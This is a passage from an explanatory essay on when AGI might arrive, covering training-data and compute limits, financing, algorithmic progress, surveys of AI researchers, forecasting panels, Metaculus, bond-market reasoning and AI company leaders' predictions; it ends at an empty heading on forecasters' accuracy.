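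The study estimates that pictures and video could roughly triple the supply of training data, but nobody knows how much they improve a model's reasoning. For example, a model that learns from videos how a cup falls might not get any better at tax law.

The more important substitute is data generated by models. A model that reasons step by step gives answers about as good as those of a model with ten times the training compute, but each answer takes ten times as much compute. Developers could therefore use an existing model's best answers to train a larger one. The study calculated that generating the data would take about as much compute as the training itself, doubling the total. If training compute grows fivefold a year, that would delay developers by only about five months.

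In 2024 nobody had shown that this works for pretraining at the largest scale, and models that learn mainly from other models' output may copy their mistakes. Reinforcement learning partly avoids the problem, because it doesn't require a good example to copy. For its Go program AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind used about 100 times as much compute to simulate games as to train on them. Genewein and colleagues think that data from practice in simulations and in the real world may overcome the data shortage relatively smoothly. This is less certain for work that no program can check.

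### Money

The New Carlisle site cost about $35 billion, or $50,000 per H100-equivalent. A training run of 2×10^29 FLOP would need 20 million H100-equivalents, which would cost $1 trillion at that price. But the computing power that a dollar buys has risen by about 30% a year, and at that rate the same equipment capacity would cost about $450 billion three years later. If the run took nine months and the equipment lasted five years, the run's share of that cost would be about $70 billion.

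Few companies could pay $450 billion from their own profits, but they may be able to borrow it. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines Anthropic's plan to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Anthropic announced the plan when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year, and investors have since committed nearly $50 billion in loans for it. Most of the money buys Google's chips, which Anthropic will lease for five years. Broadcom agreed to cover losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying, and most of that $30 billion carries 5.75% interest. Another $4.5 billion carries 8.5% interest because it has no such guarantee and would be repaid last.

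This is good evidence that finance won't be the next limit. It is weaker evidence about what would happen in a bust, because Broadcom and other guarantors earn money from the same boom. If demand for AI fell, they would have to cover their customers' debts just as their own sales were falling. The Information argues that capital is already the main bottleneck, but its article is based on a panel of executives from smaller cloud companies, which have to raise money to build. The largest companies may soon need more outside money too. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, capital expenditure by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026.

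The size of the world economy will eventually limit AI investment. That investment is approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output, and the largest cloud companies have been raising their spending on it by about 70% a year. If total AI investment kept growing that fast, it would exceed $8 trillion in 2030, between 5% and 6% of world output. The world invests only about a quarter of its output in total, including houses, roads and factories, so AI would take more than a fifth of all investment. Investors might accept this if AI were already replacing workers on a large scale, but they are unlikely to do so based only on a forecast.

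### When training would reach the ceiling

Epoch AI now estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a plausible range of four- to sixfold. The largest training run with a published estimate is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5×10^26 FLOP. The ceiling of 2×10^29 FLOP is 400 times higher. If compute grew fivefold a year from September 2025, it would reach that ceiling in mid-2029. Fourfold growth would reach it in early 2030, and sixfold growth in early 2029. At the fivefold rate, compute would reach 8×10^28 FLOP, the most that web text alone allows, in late 2028.

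These dates may be wrong, because nobody outside the companies knows how much compute went into the closed models of 2026. The training run for Grok 4, a July 2025 model, was still the largest known more than a year later. If an unpublished run had reached 5×10^27 FLOP by September 2026, the same growth would reach the ceiling around the end of 2028. If no run had exceeded Grok 4's by September 2026, it would reach the ceiling in mid-2030.

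AI companies have also moved much of their spending from training to running models. The 2024 study assumed that a company could devote 80% of its computing power to a very large training run. Epoch AI has since estimated that the electricity AI uses is split about equally between training, experiments and running models for users. If a company could devote only a third of its computing power to a training run, its largest possible run would be 2.4 times smaller, and it would reach that limit about six months earlier.

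A company might also choose not to attempt such a training run, because it can often improve results more by letting a model reason for longer, as OpenAI did with its mathematics problems. Training compute would then grow more slowly even though models were improving as fast as before.

### Better algorithms

More efficient algorithms could offset a slowdown in hardware supply, because needing a third of the compute for the same result is as good as having three times as many chips.

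Estimates of the rate vary widely. Genewein and colleagues use threefold a year and cite a newer estimate of sixfold. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a forum post from December 2025, argues for a rate as high as sixtyfold. The table shows how many years a thousandfold increase in effective compute would take at each rate.

| Yearly gain from algorithms | If compute grows fivefold a year | If compute grows twofold a year |
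|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 6-fold | 2.0 years | 2.8 years |
| 60-fold | 1.2 years | 1.4 years |

The highest rate, at which a hardware slowdown would hardly matter, applies to catching up with what other models can already do, which is easier than reaching a new level. A small model may need little compute because it learned from a larger model's answers, and the calculation leaves out the compute that went into the larger model. The post also excludes many closed models because there are no good estimates of their compute, though its writer thinks this makes the result too low.

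Progress in algorithms also depends on hardware. Researchers need chips to test new ideas, and some ideas only work in large models. If the supply of chips stopped growing, algorithms would probably improve more slowly too, so the right-hand column may be too optimistic.

### The argument for a slowdown

The philosopher Toby Ord expects scaling to slow appreciably from 2027, largely because companies can no longer improve their models cheaply by adding reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning was at first a tiny part of the cost of training. If pretraining costs $100 million and reinforcement learning $1 million, a company can do ten times as much reinforcement learning and raise the total by only 9%. Once both cost $100 million, the same tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Letting models reason for longer also improves results, but the company pays for the extra reasoning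 each time someone uses the model.

Falling prices partly address this last point. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that AI prices were falling 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that needs $1,000 of reasoning today would cost about $77 next year and $6 the year after, so high running costs would delay the use of a new ability by a year or two rather than prevent it. But falling prices don't make reinforcement learning cheap to scale again, and the most advanced models could stay expensive if each new generation needs much more reasoning than the last.

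In its study of which companies use the world's AI chips, Epoch AI gives its own reason to expect a slowdown. It estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of working AI compute at the end of 2025. Their compute was growing about fourfold a year and the world total threefold, so their share was rising. At these rates, a 20% share would grow to about 80% within five years, or in about three if the world total grows only 2.5-fold a year. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as the industry's.

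To keep up fourfold growth from then on, the industry would have to more than double its spending every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion. Epoch AI thinks this would be possible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically. It doesn't predict a sudden stop, because even constant spending would keep adding chips, and the chips would keep improving.

Ord and Epoch AI give different reasons to expect a slowdown at about the same time, which makes one before 2030 fairly likely unless AI revenue keeps growing extraordinarily fast. The slowdown had not clearly begun by late 2026, when Anthropic's spending on compute was still growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

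### Why the odds may be highest in the next few years

Many forecasting models give high odds of AGI in the next few years and lower odds for each year after that. They treat the amount of effective compute AGI needs as unknown and spread their probability over a wide range of possible amounts. The faster effective compute grows in a given year, the more of that range the year covers and the higher its odds.

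Suppose a forecaster gives an 8% chance that AGI will arrive during each of the next ten tenfold increases in effective compute, and a 20% chance that it will take more than that or never happen. If effective compute grows tenfold a year from the start of 2027, the chance of arrival is 8% a year, or 32% by the end of 2030. If growth then falls to threefold a year, as it would if only algorithms kept improving, each year covers about half of a tenfold increase, and the chance of arrival falls to 3.8% a year. The total chance that AGI has arrived then reaches 50% in 2035, compared with 2033 if growth had never slowed.

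The yearly odds also fall for someone who has waited and seen no AGI. In this example, if AGI hasn't arrived by the start of 2030, the chance that it arrives that year is 10.5%. If it still hasn't arrived by the start of 2031, the chance for that year is 5.6%.

This pattern holds only if progress toward AGI comes mainly from more effective compute. If AGI needs a discovery that has little to do with compute, there is no particular reason to expect it in the next few years. Erdil and Barnett, who both worked at Epoch AI, disagreed in a 2025 conversation despite having access to the same data on chips and power. Barnett expected it to take 10 to 15 years for AI to push economic growth above 5% a year, and Erdil expected about 35. Erdil was impressed by how fast AI companies' revenue had grown, but he saw no clear trend to extrapolate in AI's ability to carry out a long plan and adapt it when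 circumstances change, which he thought most jobs require.

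## What surveys of AI researchers have found

Erdil and Barnett looked at the same data and estimated dates at least twenty years apart, so the opinion of one or two specialists is a poor guide to what the field expects. Surveys of AI researchers give a broader picture, and surveys about human-level AI date back to 1972. Respondents know the technology well, but most have no special skill in forecasting. The resulting dates also depend heavily on the wording of the questions and on how analysts combine the answers.

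### From 1972 to 2019

In 1972 the British computer scientist Donald Michie asked 67 British and American researchers when computers would reach the intelligence of an adult human. Almost nobody expected it in less than 20 years. The rest were split roughly evenly between 20 years, 50 years and more than 50, so the middle answer was 50 years, or 2022. ChatGPT, released late that year, was still well short of an adult's intelligence.

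Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel questioned 21 people at a 2009 conference on AGI. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that by 2040 a machine would pass the Turing test, which requires it to be mistaken for a person in a written conversation. The sample was small, and people who attend a conference on AGI probably take it more seriously than most researchers do.

In 2012–13, Müller and Bostrom surveyed a wider group, inviting 549 people and receiving 170 replies. Respondents' median date for a machine that could do most professions about as well as a typical person was again 2040. The median was also 2040 among people who had attended AGI conferences, but 2050 among the 29 respondents from a list of the hundred most-cited AI researchers.

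Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018. The median forecast was a 50% chance that by 2043 AI could do 90% of the tasks people are paid to do, and a 50% chance that by 2068 it could do 99% of them.

A year later, Baobao Zhang and colleagues invited 2,652 authors from two leading machine-learning conferences to take a survey, and 524 took part. They gave a 50% chance that by 2060 machines would be better than the typical paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. That is 17 years later than the date given for the similar 90% question in 2018. Opinion is unlikely to have changed that much in a year, so most of the difference probably comes from who was surveyed and how the question was worded.

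### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts asks almost the same questions in each survey, which makes the results easier to compare. It invites researchers who have recently published in leading AI conferences or journals. The first surveys covered two of these venues, and those since 2023 have covered six. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) gives the dates for the first three surveys, and the Hungarian news site Portfolio gives those for the fourth. Each date is the year by which the combined forecast reaches 50%.

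| Survey | Respondents | HLMI | Years ahead | FAOL | Gap between the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 38 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 | 56 years |

Portfolio gives the 2022 survey's forecast as 2059, while Grace and colleagues give it as 2060 but also describe it as 37 years away, which would be 2059. The discrepancy is probably due to rounding, because the respondents answered in the middle of the year. Both sources give 2061 for the 2016 survey.

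Most of the change in the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) came between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, when it moved 13 years earlier. ChatGPT came out during that time. The conferences and journals added to the survey don't explain the shift, because researchers who published in them gave similar answers to those from the original two venues.

Researchers' forecasts for particular tasks changed much less. The 2022 and 2023 surveys had 32 tasks in common, such as folding laundry, and the expected dates moved only one year earlier on average. Most of these tasks were expected within ten years, so their dates couldn't have moved by 13 years, as the date for HLMI did. But the expected wait for HLMI fell by more than a third, and the wait for the tasks fell by a much smaller proportion. Respondents seem to have revised their general outlook more than their view of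 what AI would do next. Compared with the 2016 survey, they expected 15 of 18 tasks to come later, although they expected HLMI sooner.

AI Impacts ran the latest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. It sent 19,874 invitations to people who had published in 2023. According to Portfolio, 2,052 people (about 10%) replied, and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake. Its 2023 survey had more respondents (2,778), although AI Impacts calls the 2024 survey the largest survey of AI researchers at the time.

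The results came out 21 months after the survey, so the respondents had answered before GPT-5 and the mathematical results of 2026.

In the more recent Cybernews poll of 103 researchers, Playtech reports that in October 2026, 22.3% thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 19.4% expected it in three to five years. The median answer is therefore near the start of the three-to-five-year range, or about 2029. That is 13 years earlier than the latest HLMI date, but Cybernews set a much easier test, a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, which leaves out physical work and cost. Because the tests differ, comparing the two polls doesn't show how much opinion changed after 2024.

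### How the answers become a date

No respondent in the AI Impacts surveys has to draw a whole forecast. Each gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Half of them receive three dates, such as 10, 20 and 40 years from now, and estimate the chance of HLMI by each. The other half receive the probabilities 10%, 50% and 90%, and estimate how many years it will take to reach each one. The analysts then turn these answers into a date:

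1. They fit a smooth curve to each respondent's three points, which gives that person's probability for every year.
2. For each year, they average the probabilities from all the curves.
3. They read off the year in which this average reaches 50%.

Suppose three researchers answer in 2024:

| Chance of HLMI within | Ana | Ben | Carla | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 50% | 20% | 0% | 23% |
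| 20 years | 70% | 50% | 0% | 40% |
| 40 years | 90% | 80% | 10% | 60% |

If straight lines connect the points, the average reaches 50% after 30 years, in 2054. Ana's 50% date is 2034, Ben's is 2044, and Carla's is after 2064. The median of these dates is 2044, ten years earlier than the date from the average.

The two methods differ because the average depends on how sure people are. Carla is almost certain that HLMI won't arrive soon, which pulls the average down more than Ana's milder optimism pulls it up. If Ana were certain that HLMI would arrive within ten years, the average would reach 50% in 2044. The median date would be 2044 in both cases, since Ana's date would still be the earliest and Carla's the latest.

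The AI Impacts data show a similar difference. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the first survey, gives a median answer of 100 years, or 2116, for a 50% chance of full automation of labor (FAOL), but the averaged curve reaches 50% only in 2136. Part of this difference may come from the question wording, because the curve also includes respondents who estimated probabilities instead of years.

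Averaging the dates doesn't solve the problem, because a few enormous answers can dominate the mean. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the 2023 data and found that the mean answer for a 50% chance of full automation of labor (FAOL) was about 784,000 years, while the median was 70 years.

Averaging probabilities reduces the distortion, but a minority of respondents can still delay the later part of the forecast. In Adamczewski's calculation, the average chance of FAOL doesn't reach 80% until 2843. Most respondents are nearly certain that it will be possible by 2500, but the others hold the average down. Adamczewski prefers to take the median probability for each year, though he has very little confidence that this is an improvement. The type of curve matters much less. The one AI Impacts uses often can't pass through all three of a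 respondent's points, but when Adamczewski replaced it with one that always does, the combined forecast hardly changed.

### Why two similar questions give such different dates

In the latest survey, the dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) are 56 years apart, though they should be close because an occupation is made up of tasks.

Zvi, in *AI Impacts Survey* (2024), asked whether researchers really expect AI to become better than people at everything and then go largely unused for generations. But slow adoption shouldn't affect either date, because respondents to both questions were instructed to consider feasibility, not adoption. Some may have ignored the instruction and pictured real employers, unions and regulators when they read the word "occupation".

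Few researchers, if any, contradicted themselves, because AI Impacts gives the two questions to different people, chosen at random. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 774 answered the one about full automation of labor (FAOL).

Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but they point out two other differences between the questions. The first is that only the HLMI question asks people to assume that science continues without major disruption. Someone who thinks a war might stop AI research should therefore give a later date for FAOL. This can explain some of the gap, but respondents would have to think such disasters very likely for it to explain 56 years.

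The other difference between the two questions is what respondents read first. Before the FAOL question, they estimate when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then have to think of an existing occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought about a midwife's work, for example, will probably give a later date than someone who has just read the phrase "every task". AI Impacts could test this explanation by asking the same questions about occupations before the HLMI question.

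The 2023 survey also asked respondents how far their own area of AI had come towards human level since they started working in it. If each area continued at the same speed, the median area would reach human level in 19 years. This is much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 years for FAOL. But HLMI requires even the slowest area to reach human level, and the median doesn't show how long the slowest would take.

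Adamczewski treats high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) as two wordings of one question. When he gave them equal weight and used median probabilities, the 2023 answers implied a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He recommends quoting the 20% and 80% dates instead of a single year. That range doesn't show how much the researchers disagreed. A quarter of them put the chance by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%.

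Combining the two makes less sense if the respondents who answered about occupations were thinking of adoption, because 2073 would then blend forecasts of two different events. But quoting only the HLMI date, as most people do, is worse. Adamczewski found seven academic articles that cited either date from the 2023 survey, of which six gave only HLMI and one gave both.

### Asking for a year or a probability

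Respondents also give earlier dates when asked for a year than when asked for a probability. In 2023, those asked for years gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 17 years, while those asked for probabilities gave it a 50% chance within 34. AI Impacts found the same pattern in 2016 and 2022, and it also appears in questions about single occupations. For example, respondents asked for the chance that machines could replace retail salespeople by 2043 gave a median of 50%, but about 85% of those asked when the chance would reach 50% named 2043 or earlier.

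There is no established explanation. One possibility is that a sceptic can easily answer 0% for all three dates, but can't answer "never" when asked for a number of years, and so may write 50 or 100. The dates in the question may also influence the answers. Someone estimating the chance of an extraordinary event within ten years may start from a low number and then raise it too little for 20 and 40 years.

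The 17-year difference is larger than the change in the HLMI date between any two consecutive surveys, so relying on the specific year 2042 is risky. The shift from 2061 to 2042 is more reliable, because every survey used both wordings and any bias they cause should be about the same each time.

### Who answers

About 90% of the people AI Impacts invited to take its survey in 2024 didn't answer, and the results could be badly off if their opinions differed from those of the people who did. A reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a post about the previous survey, objected that researchers who don't worry about AI may never have opened that survey.

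Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, answers such objections in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The 2023 survey had a 15% response rate. She cites an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median rate of 26%, but only about 10% for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations. A similar recent survey of AI researchers had a 4% response rate. AI Impacts also pays respondents, often $50, and sends them several reminders. About 95% of those who started the 2023 survey finished it.

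These are good reasons to think the survey is better than most, but a normal response rate can still produce a biased sample. If the 10% who answered in 2024 gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2042, and the other 90% would have given it 40%, the average for the whole group would be 41%. In the 2023 survey, the average probability rose by about one percentage point a year between 20 and 40 years ahead. At that rate, the group's average would reach 50% about nine years later, around 2051.

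AI Impacts has checked for this kind of bias by comparing people who answered with people who didn't. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were 84% as likely as average to answer, and those who did expected HLMI earlier, so correcting for this would make the estimated date earlier. The check covers only characteristics that AI Impacts could look up, which don't include people's opinions about AGI.

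The survey invitation doesn't mention the risks of AI, and AI Impacts argues convincingly that few people take part because they are worried about those risks. Self-selection could still bias the forecast dates, because the 2023 invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress", which may appeal more to people who expect a lot of progress.

Selection may also happen much earlier, when people choose a career, because someone who thinks human-level AI is centuries away has less reason to go into the field. A higher response rate would not correct this, because everyone on the mailing list is an AI researcher. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, AGI conference-goers gave dates ten years earlier than the most-cited researchers did, which suggests that enthusiasm for AGI brings dates forward. But most of the people AI Impacts surveys are not AGI enthusiasts. Only 10.3% said that the social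 effects of smarter-than-human machines had been a particular interest. Researchers also often see their own systems fail, which may make them more cautious than outsiders.

Staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds researchers to survey. In December 2024 some of them would have known about results that other researchers saw only months later. They probably expected AGI sooner, so including more of them would have made the estimated date earlier, though it's less clear that it would have made it more accurate, since many of them own shares whose value depends on rapid progress.

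### Always twenty years away

A common joke is that human-level AI is always twenty years away. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested this in 2012 on 95 predictions from the previous six decades. More than a third predicted that AI would arrive 15 to 25 years later, and experts chose that range about as often as amateurs. A date that near is exciting, and nobody will hold the predictor to it soon.

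Most of the people in their collection had volunteered a prediction, for example in a book or an interview. Surveys also reach people who would never volunteer one, and their results fit the joke less well. Michie's median was 50 years ahead, Baum's about 30, and Zhang's about 40. The HLMI date was 45 years ahead in 2016 and 38 in 2022. Between 2016 and 2024 the date moved 19 years earlier, whereas it would have moved eight years later if researchers always gave the same number of years ahead. The dates for FAOL have never been close to 25 years ahead.

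The two latest HLMI dates fall within Armstrong and Sotala's range, at 24 and 18 years. Individual answers also look like convenient round numbers. In 2023, the median answers from people who estimated years were 5 years for a 10% chance of HLMI, 20 years for 50%, and 50 years for 90%. A researcher who writes "20" may have no reason to prefer it to 15 or 30.

Future surveys could help separate the two explanations. If respondents are following the evidence and AI keeps improving as fast as it did in 2025 and 2026, their estimates of the time left until HLMI should keep shrinking, to perhaps ten years or less by the end of the decade. If respondents in 2030 still put HLMI about 18 years away, despite much better machines, the joke will look more like a description of how researchers answer.

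## Forecasting panels, markets and company leaders

Few AI researchers have a record of forecasting well, but superforecasters do, and some organisations ask both them and specialists when AGI will arrive. The prices investors pay for bonds and shares also give some indication of what they expect. The heads of AI companies base their dates partly on models that nobody outside their companies has seen. In 2026 these groups' dates for AGI ranged from the end of that year to around 2050, partly because they define it differently.

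### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute runs monthly surveys of a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results of the eighth round, held between 20 April and 11 May. The question defined AGI as a commercially available AI system that meets two conditions:

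1. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile (by 2025 standards) on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in the job.
2. Running it costs no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour.

This test is stricter than the definition in OpenAI's charter, because a system fails if there is a single office job it can't do. It is easier to meet than HLMI, because it leaves out physical work and lets the machine cost more than the worker. A footnote in the report words the test differently, as beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

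Panel members estimated the chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists. The median answer was 80% among both experts and superforecasters. Assuming that this happens, the experts' median estimate of the date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

The experts give a 20% chance that AGI won't arrive this century, so the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40% (80% × 50%). It reaches 50% only in the late 2050s. These figures are rough, because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people.

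Panel members must also forecast other people's opinions to answer the question. A member who expects AGI in 2040, but thinks her colleagues will argue about it until 2045, should answer 2045. The dispute over GPT-6 Astra suggests that such an argument could be long.

In the same survey, the experts gave an average chance of 35% that by 2040 AI will matter at least as much as agriculture did. Their AGI answers imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Part of the difference may come from comparing an average with medians, since a few very confident people can raise an average. The two answers can also both be right, because AI that fails the survey's strict test for AGI could still transform the economy.

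### Metaculus

Metaculus is a website where anyone can make forecasts and change them at any time. It scores users on their accuracy, and its headline figure combines their forecasts. It has two main questions about AGI. The easier one, now about "weakly general AI", began as Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*. It requires a single system that can do four things:

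- pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, a chatbot competition
- score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a reader can tell what an ambiguous pronoun refers to
- match the 75th percentile of students on the maths section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, from pictures of the pages
- learn the video game Montezuma's Revenge well enough to explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play

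Models of late 2026 could probably do most of this easily, yet the question is still open. One reason may be that the rules allow fewer than ten SAT exams in the system's training data, and a model trained on much of the web has probably exceeded that limit. Somebody also has to demonstrate one system doing all four things, or its developers have to state credibly that it can, so forecasters are partly predicting whether anyone will bother to do either.

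The harder question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, requires a system to pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges ask difficult questions and can send images and audio. According to Longterm Wiki, the system is also tested on robotics, the MMLU set of exam questions and the APPS set of programming problems. The wiki cautions that a system could pass without being autonomous enough to replace a worker.

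The dates for the harder question have moved a great deal. TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026) puts the Metaculus median in 2020 at roughly 50 years away. By February 2025, the median on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) was April 2030. It then moved later, to July 2032 by August and to June 2033 in October. In late October 2026 it was 8 November 2030, and the middle half of the forecast ran from March 2028 to October 2036.

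Within 20 months, the median moved three years later and then more than two and a half years earlier. Forecasters should revise their estimates when they learn something new, but swings this large in both directions suggest that the evidence for any particular year is weak.

The forecast date for weakly general AI has also swung. The Decoder reported that it once fell from October 2042 to January 2026 in about a year. January 2026 passed without anyone announcing such a system, but that doesn't show the forecast was bad, because a median leaves a 50% chance of a later date. In June 2026 the Metaculus median was June 2028, and by late October it was September 2027.

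### What interest rates imply

People who bet on AGI can lose money, which gives them a reason to be careful. TechBullion reports that in January 2026 users of the betting site Kalshi gave OpenAI a 40% chance of achieving AGI by 2030. But far more money depends on the bond market, and in 2023 the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued that bond prices show whether investors expect transformative AI. They start from a standard formula:

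r = ρ + θg

- r is the real interest rate, the rate after subtracting inflation.
- ρ measures impatience, or how much people prefer a dollar's worth of spending now to the same spending next year.
- θ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer.
- g is the expected growth of their spending.

People who expect to be much richer soon want to save less and borrow more, which pushes up interest rates. If ρ is 1% and θ is 1, expected growth of 2% gives a real interest rate of 3%, and growth of 10% gives 11%. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) calculates that if AI raised growth to 30%, interest rates would settle at about 35%.

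Fear of AI should also raise interest rates. If people see a 2% chance each year that everyone will die, they have less reason to save for old age, which raises rates by about 2 percentage points. High rates would therefore show that investors expect something dramatic, but not whether they expect it to be good.

Actual rates have been much lower than these. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) puts the average yield on long-term US government bonds in its 2023–24 comparison at around 4.25%. With inflation of 2%, that is a real rate of a little over 2%. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) uses similar reasoning to argue that investors give AGI a low probability.

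This is good evidence that investors are not confident of explosive growth, but it doesn't show that they think it very unlikely. Suppose that growth over the next 30 years will be either 2% or 10% a year, and that investors are unsure which. With ρ and θ as before, the interest rate on a 30-year bond would be:

| Chance of 10% growth | Real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 20% | 3.7% |
| 50% | 5.0% |
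| 80% | 7.3% |
| 100% | 11.0% |

The rate rises slowly at first because savers care most about the futures in which they will need the money. After 30 years of 10% growth, people would be about 20 times richer and the bond would hardly matter to them, so its value depends mainly on what happens if growth stays slow. A one-in-five chance of a boom adds only 0.7 percentage points, which would be hard to detect among the other influences on interest rates.

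Rates may also stay low because the people who buy bonds don't expect to share in the growth. A worker who thinks AI will take her job in five years should save more now, which pushes rates down. An investor who is sure that rates will rise can bet on it, but he could run out of money if he has to wait ten years. He could instead borrow at today's low rates and spend the money before AGI arrives. If enough large investors did this, rates would rise long before AGI arrived, so the lack of such a rise is still some evidence that they don't expect AGI soon.

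Later tests measure how bond prices respond to news. According to *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) found that a set of model releases by leading companies in 2023–24 lowered long-term yields by a total of 1.5 percentage points. The formula implies that investors either lowered their expectations of growth or became less afraid of a catastrophe, neither of which is an obvious response to better AI.

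The later paper adds open-weight models to the comparison. Yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around a typical proprietary release and rose by about the same amount around a typical open one. With both kinds included, the total effect is hard to distinguish from zero. The comparison covers 15 trading days on either side of each release, about six weeks in which investors also respond to inflation figures and central bank decisions. So these tests don't yet show whether investors expect transformative AI.

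Share prices are no easier to interpret. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* predicts that if investors expected AGI, they would pay more for companies that own or supply it and less for companies it could replace. Shares in AI and chip companies have risen enormously since 2023, but an ordinary boom in useful software would raise them too.

### What company leaders say

The leaders of AI companies mostly give dates before 2030, for quite different achievements:

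| Who | Date | What they expect |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, xAI (January 2026) | End of 2026 | AGI |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic (January 2025) | 2027 or early 2028 | AI "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks" |
| Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft AI (February 2026) | February to August 2027 | Human-level performance on most professional tasks |
| OpenAI (September 2026) | March 2028 | An automated AI researcher |
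| Shane Legg, Google DeepMind (December 2025) | 50% chance by 2028 | "Minimal AGI" |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind (October 2026) | 2028 or 2029 | The full range of human cognitive abilities |

OpenAI's date is a target, so the company could miss it without having made a false prediction. An automated AI researcher that could do nothing else would not be AGI.

Legg defines minimal AGI as an agent that can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that he expects full AGI, which would have exceptional abilities such as developing new scientific theories, three to six years after minimal AGI. He would accept that an AI was AGI if it passed a broad set of typical human tasks and teams with full access to the system then spent months looking for a weak point without finding one.

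Hassabis proposes what he calls the Einstein Test, according to Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026). Developers would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could work out general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. Almost no human could pass this test, and it resembles Legg's full AGI much more than his minimal version. So although both men name 2028, Hassabis is more optimistic, since Legg's figures put full AGI around 2031 to 2034.

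Company leaders see their companies' unreleased results, such as OpenAI's proposed Navier–Stokes solution, but they also need investors, customers and staff, who are easier to attract if AGI seems close. They may also have political reasons for saying it is close. Tom's Guide reports that Hassabis has acknowledged that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take AI more seriously.

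His dates have nevertheless changed in a way that fits the evidence. In December 2025 he said that AGI could be five to ten years away, and by May 2026 he was suggesting about 2030. In October, after a period of very fast progress, he changed his estimate to two to three years. Legg's forecast is harder to explain by commercial interest because it has stayed the same. Fortune (2025) reports that his median has been 2028 for decades, since long before companies could sell language models.

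Sceptics give later dates or reject the companies' methods. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks AGI is about a decade away because today's agents are not close to general ability. Yann LeCun doubts that language models can reach human-level intelligence. He also has a commercial interest, since he runs a start-up developing an alternative. Excluding everyone with a commercial interest would therefore remove some of the best-informed people on both sides.

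Checking their earlier predictions is more useful. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists five prominent forecasts whose deadlines had passed by September 2026, and only one came true. Company leaders made three of the five, and all three failed: Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code, Sam Altman that agents would join the workforce in 2025, and Musk that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year. But the site selects the most prominent predictions, and it counts a prediction that comes true six months late the same as one that never does.

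Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, is more favourable to the leaders in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He compared the previous 18 months of progress with forecasts by several groups and found that company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. What they predicted would take six months usually took six to eighteen. If Hassabis's two to three years stretched in the same proportion, AGI would arrive between 2028 and 2035. Nobody knows whether they will, because the predictions Todd checked were for shorter periods and easier achievements.

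### How accurate the forecasters have been

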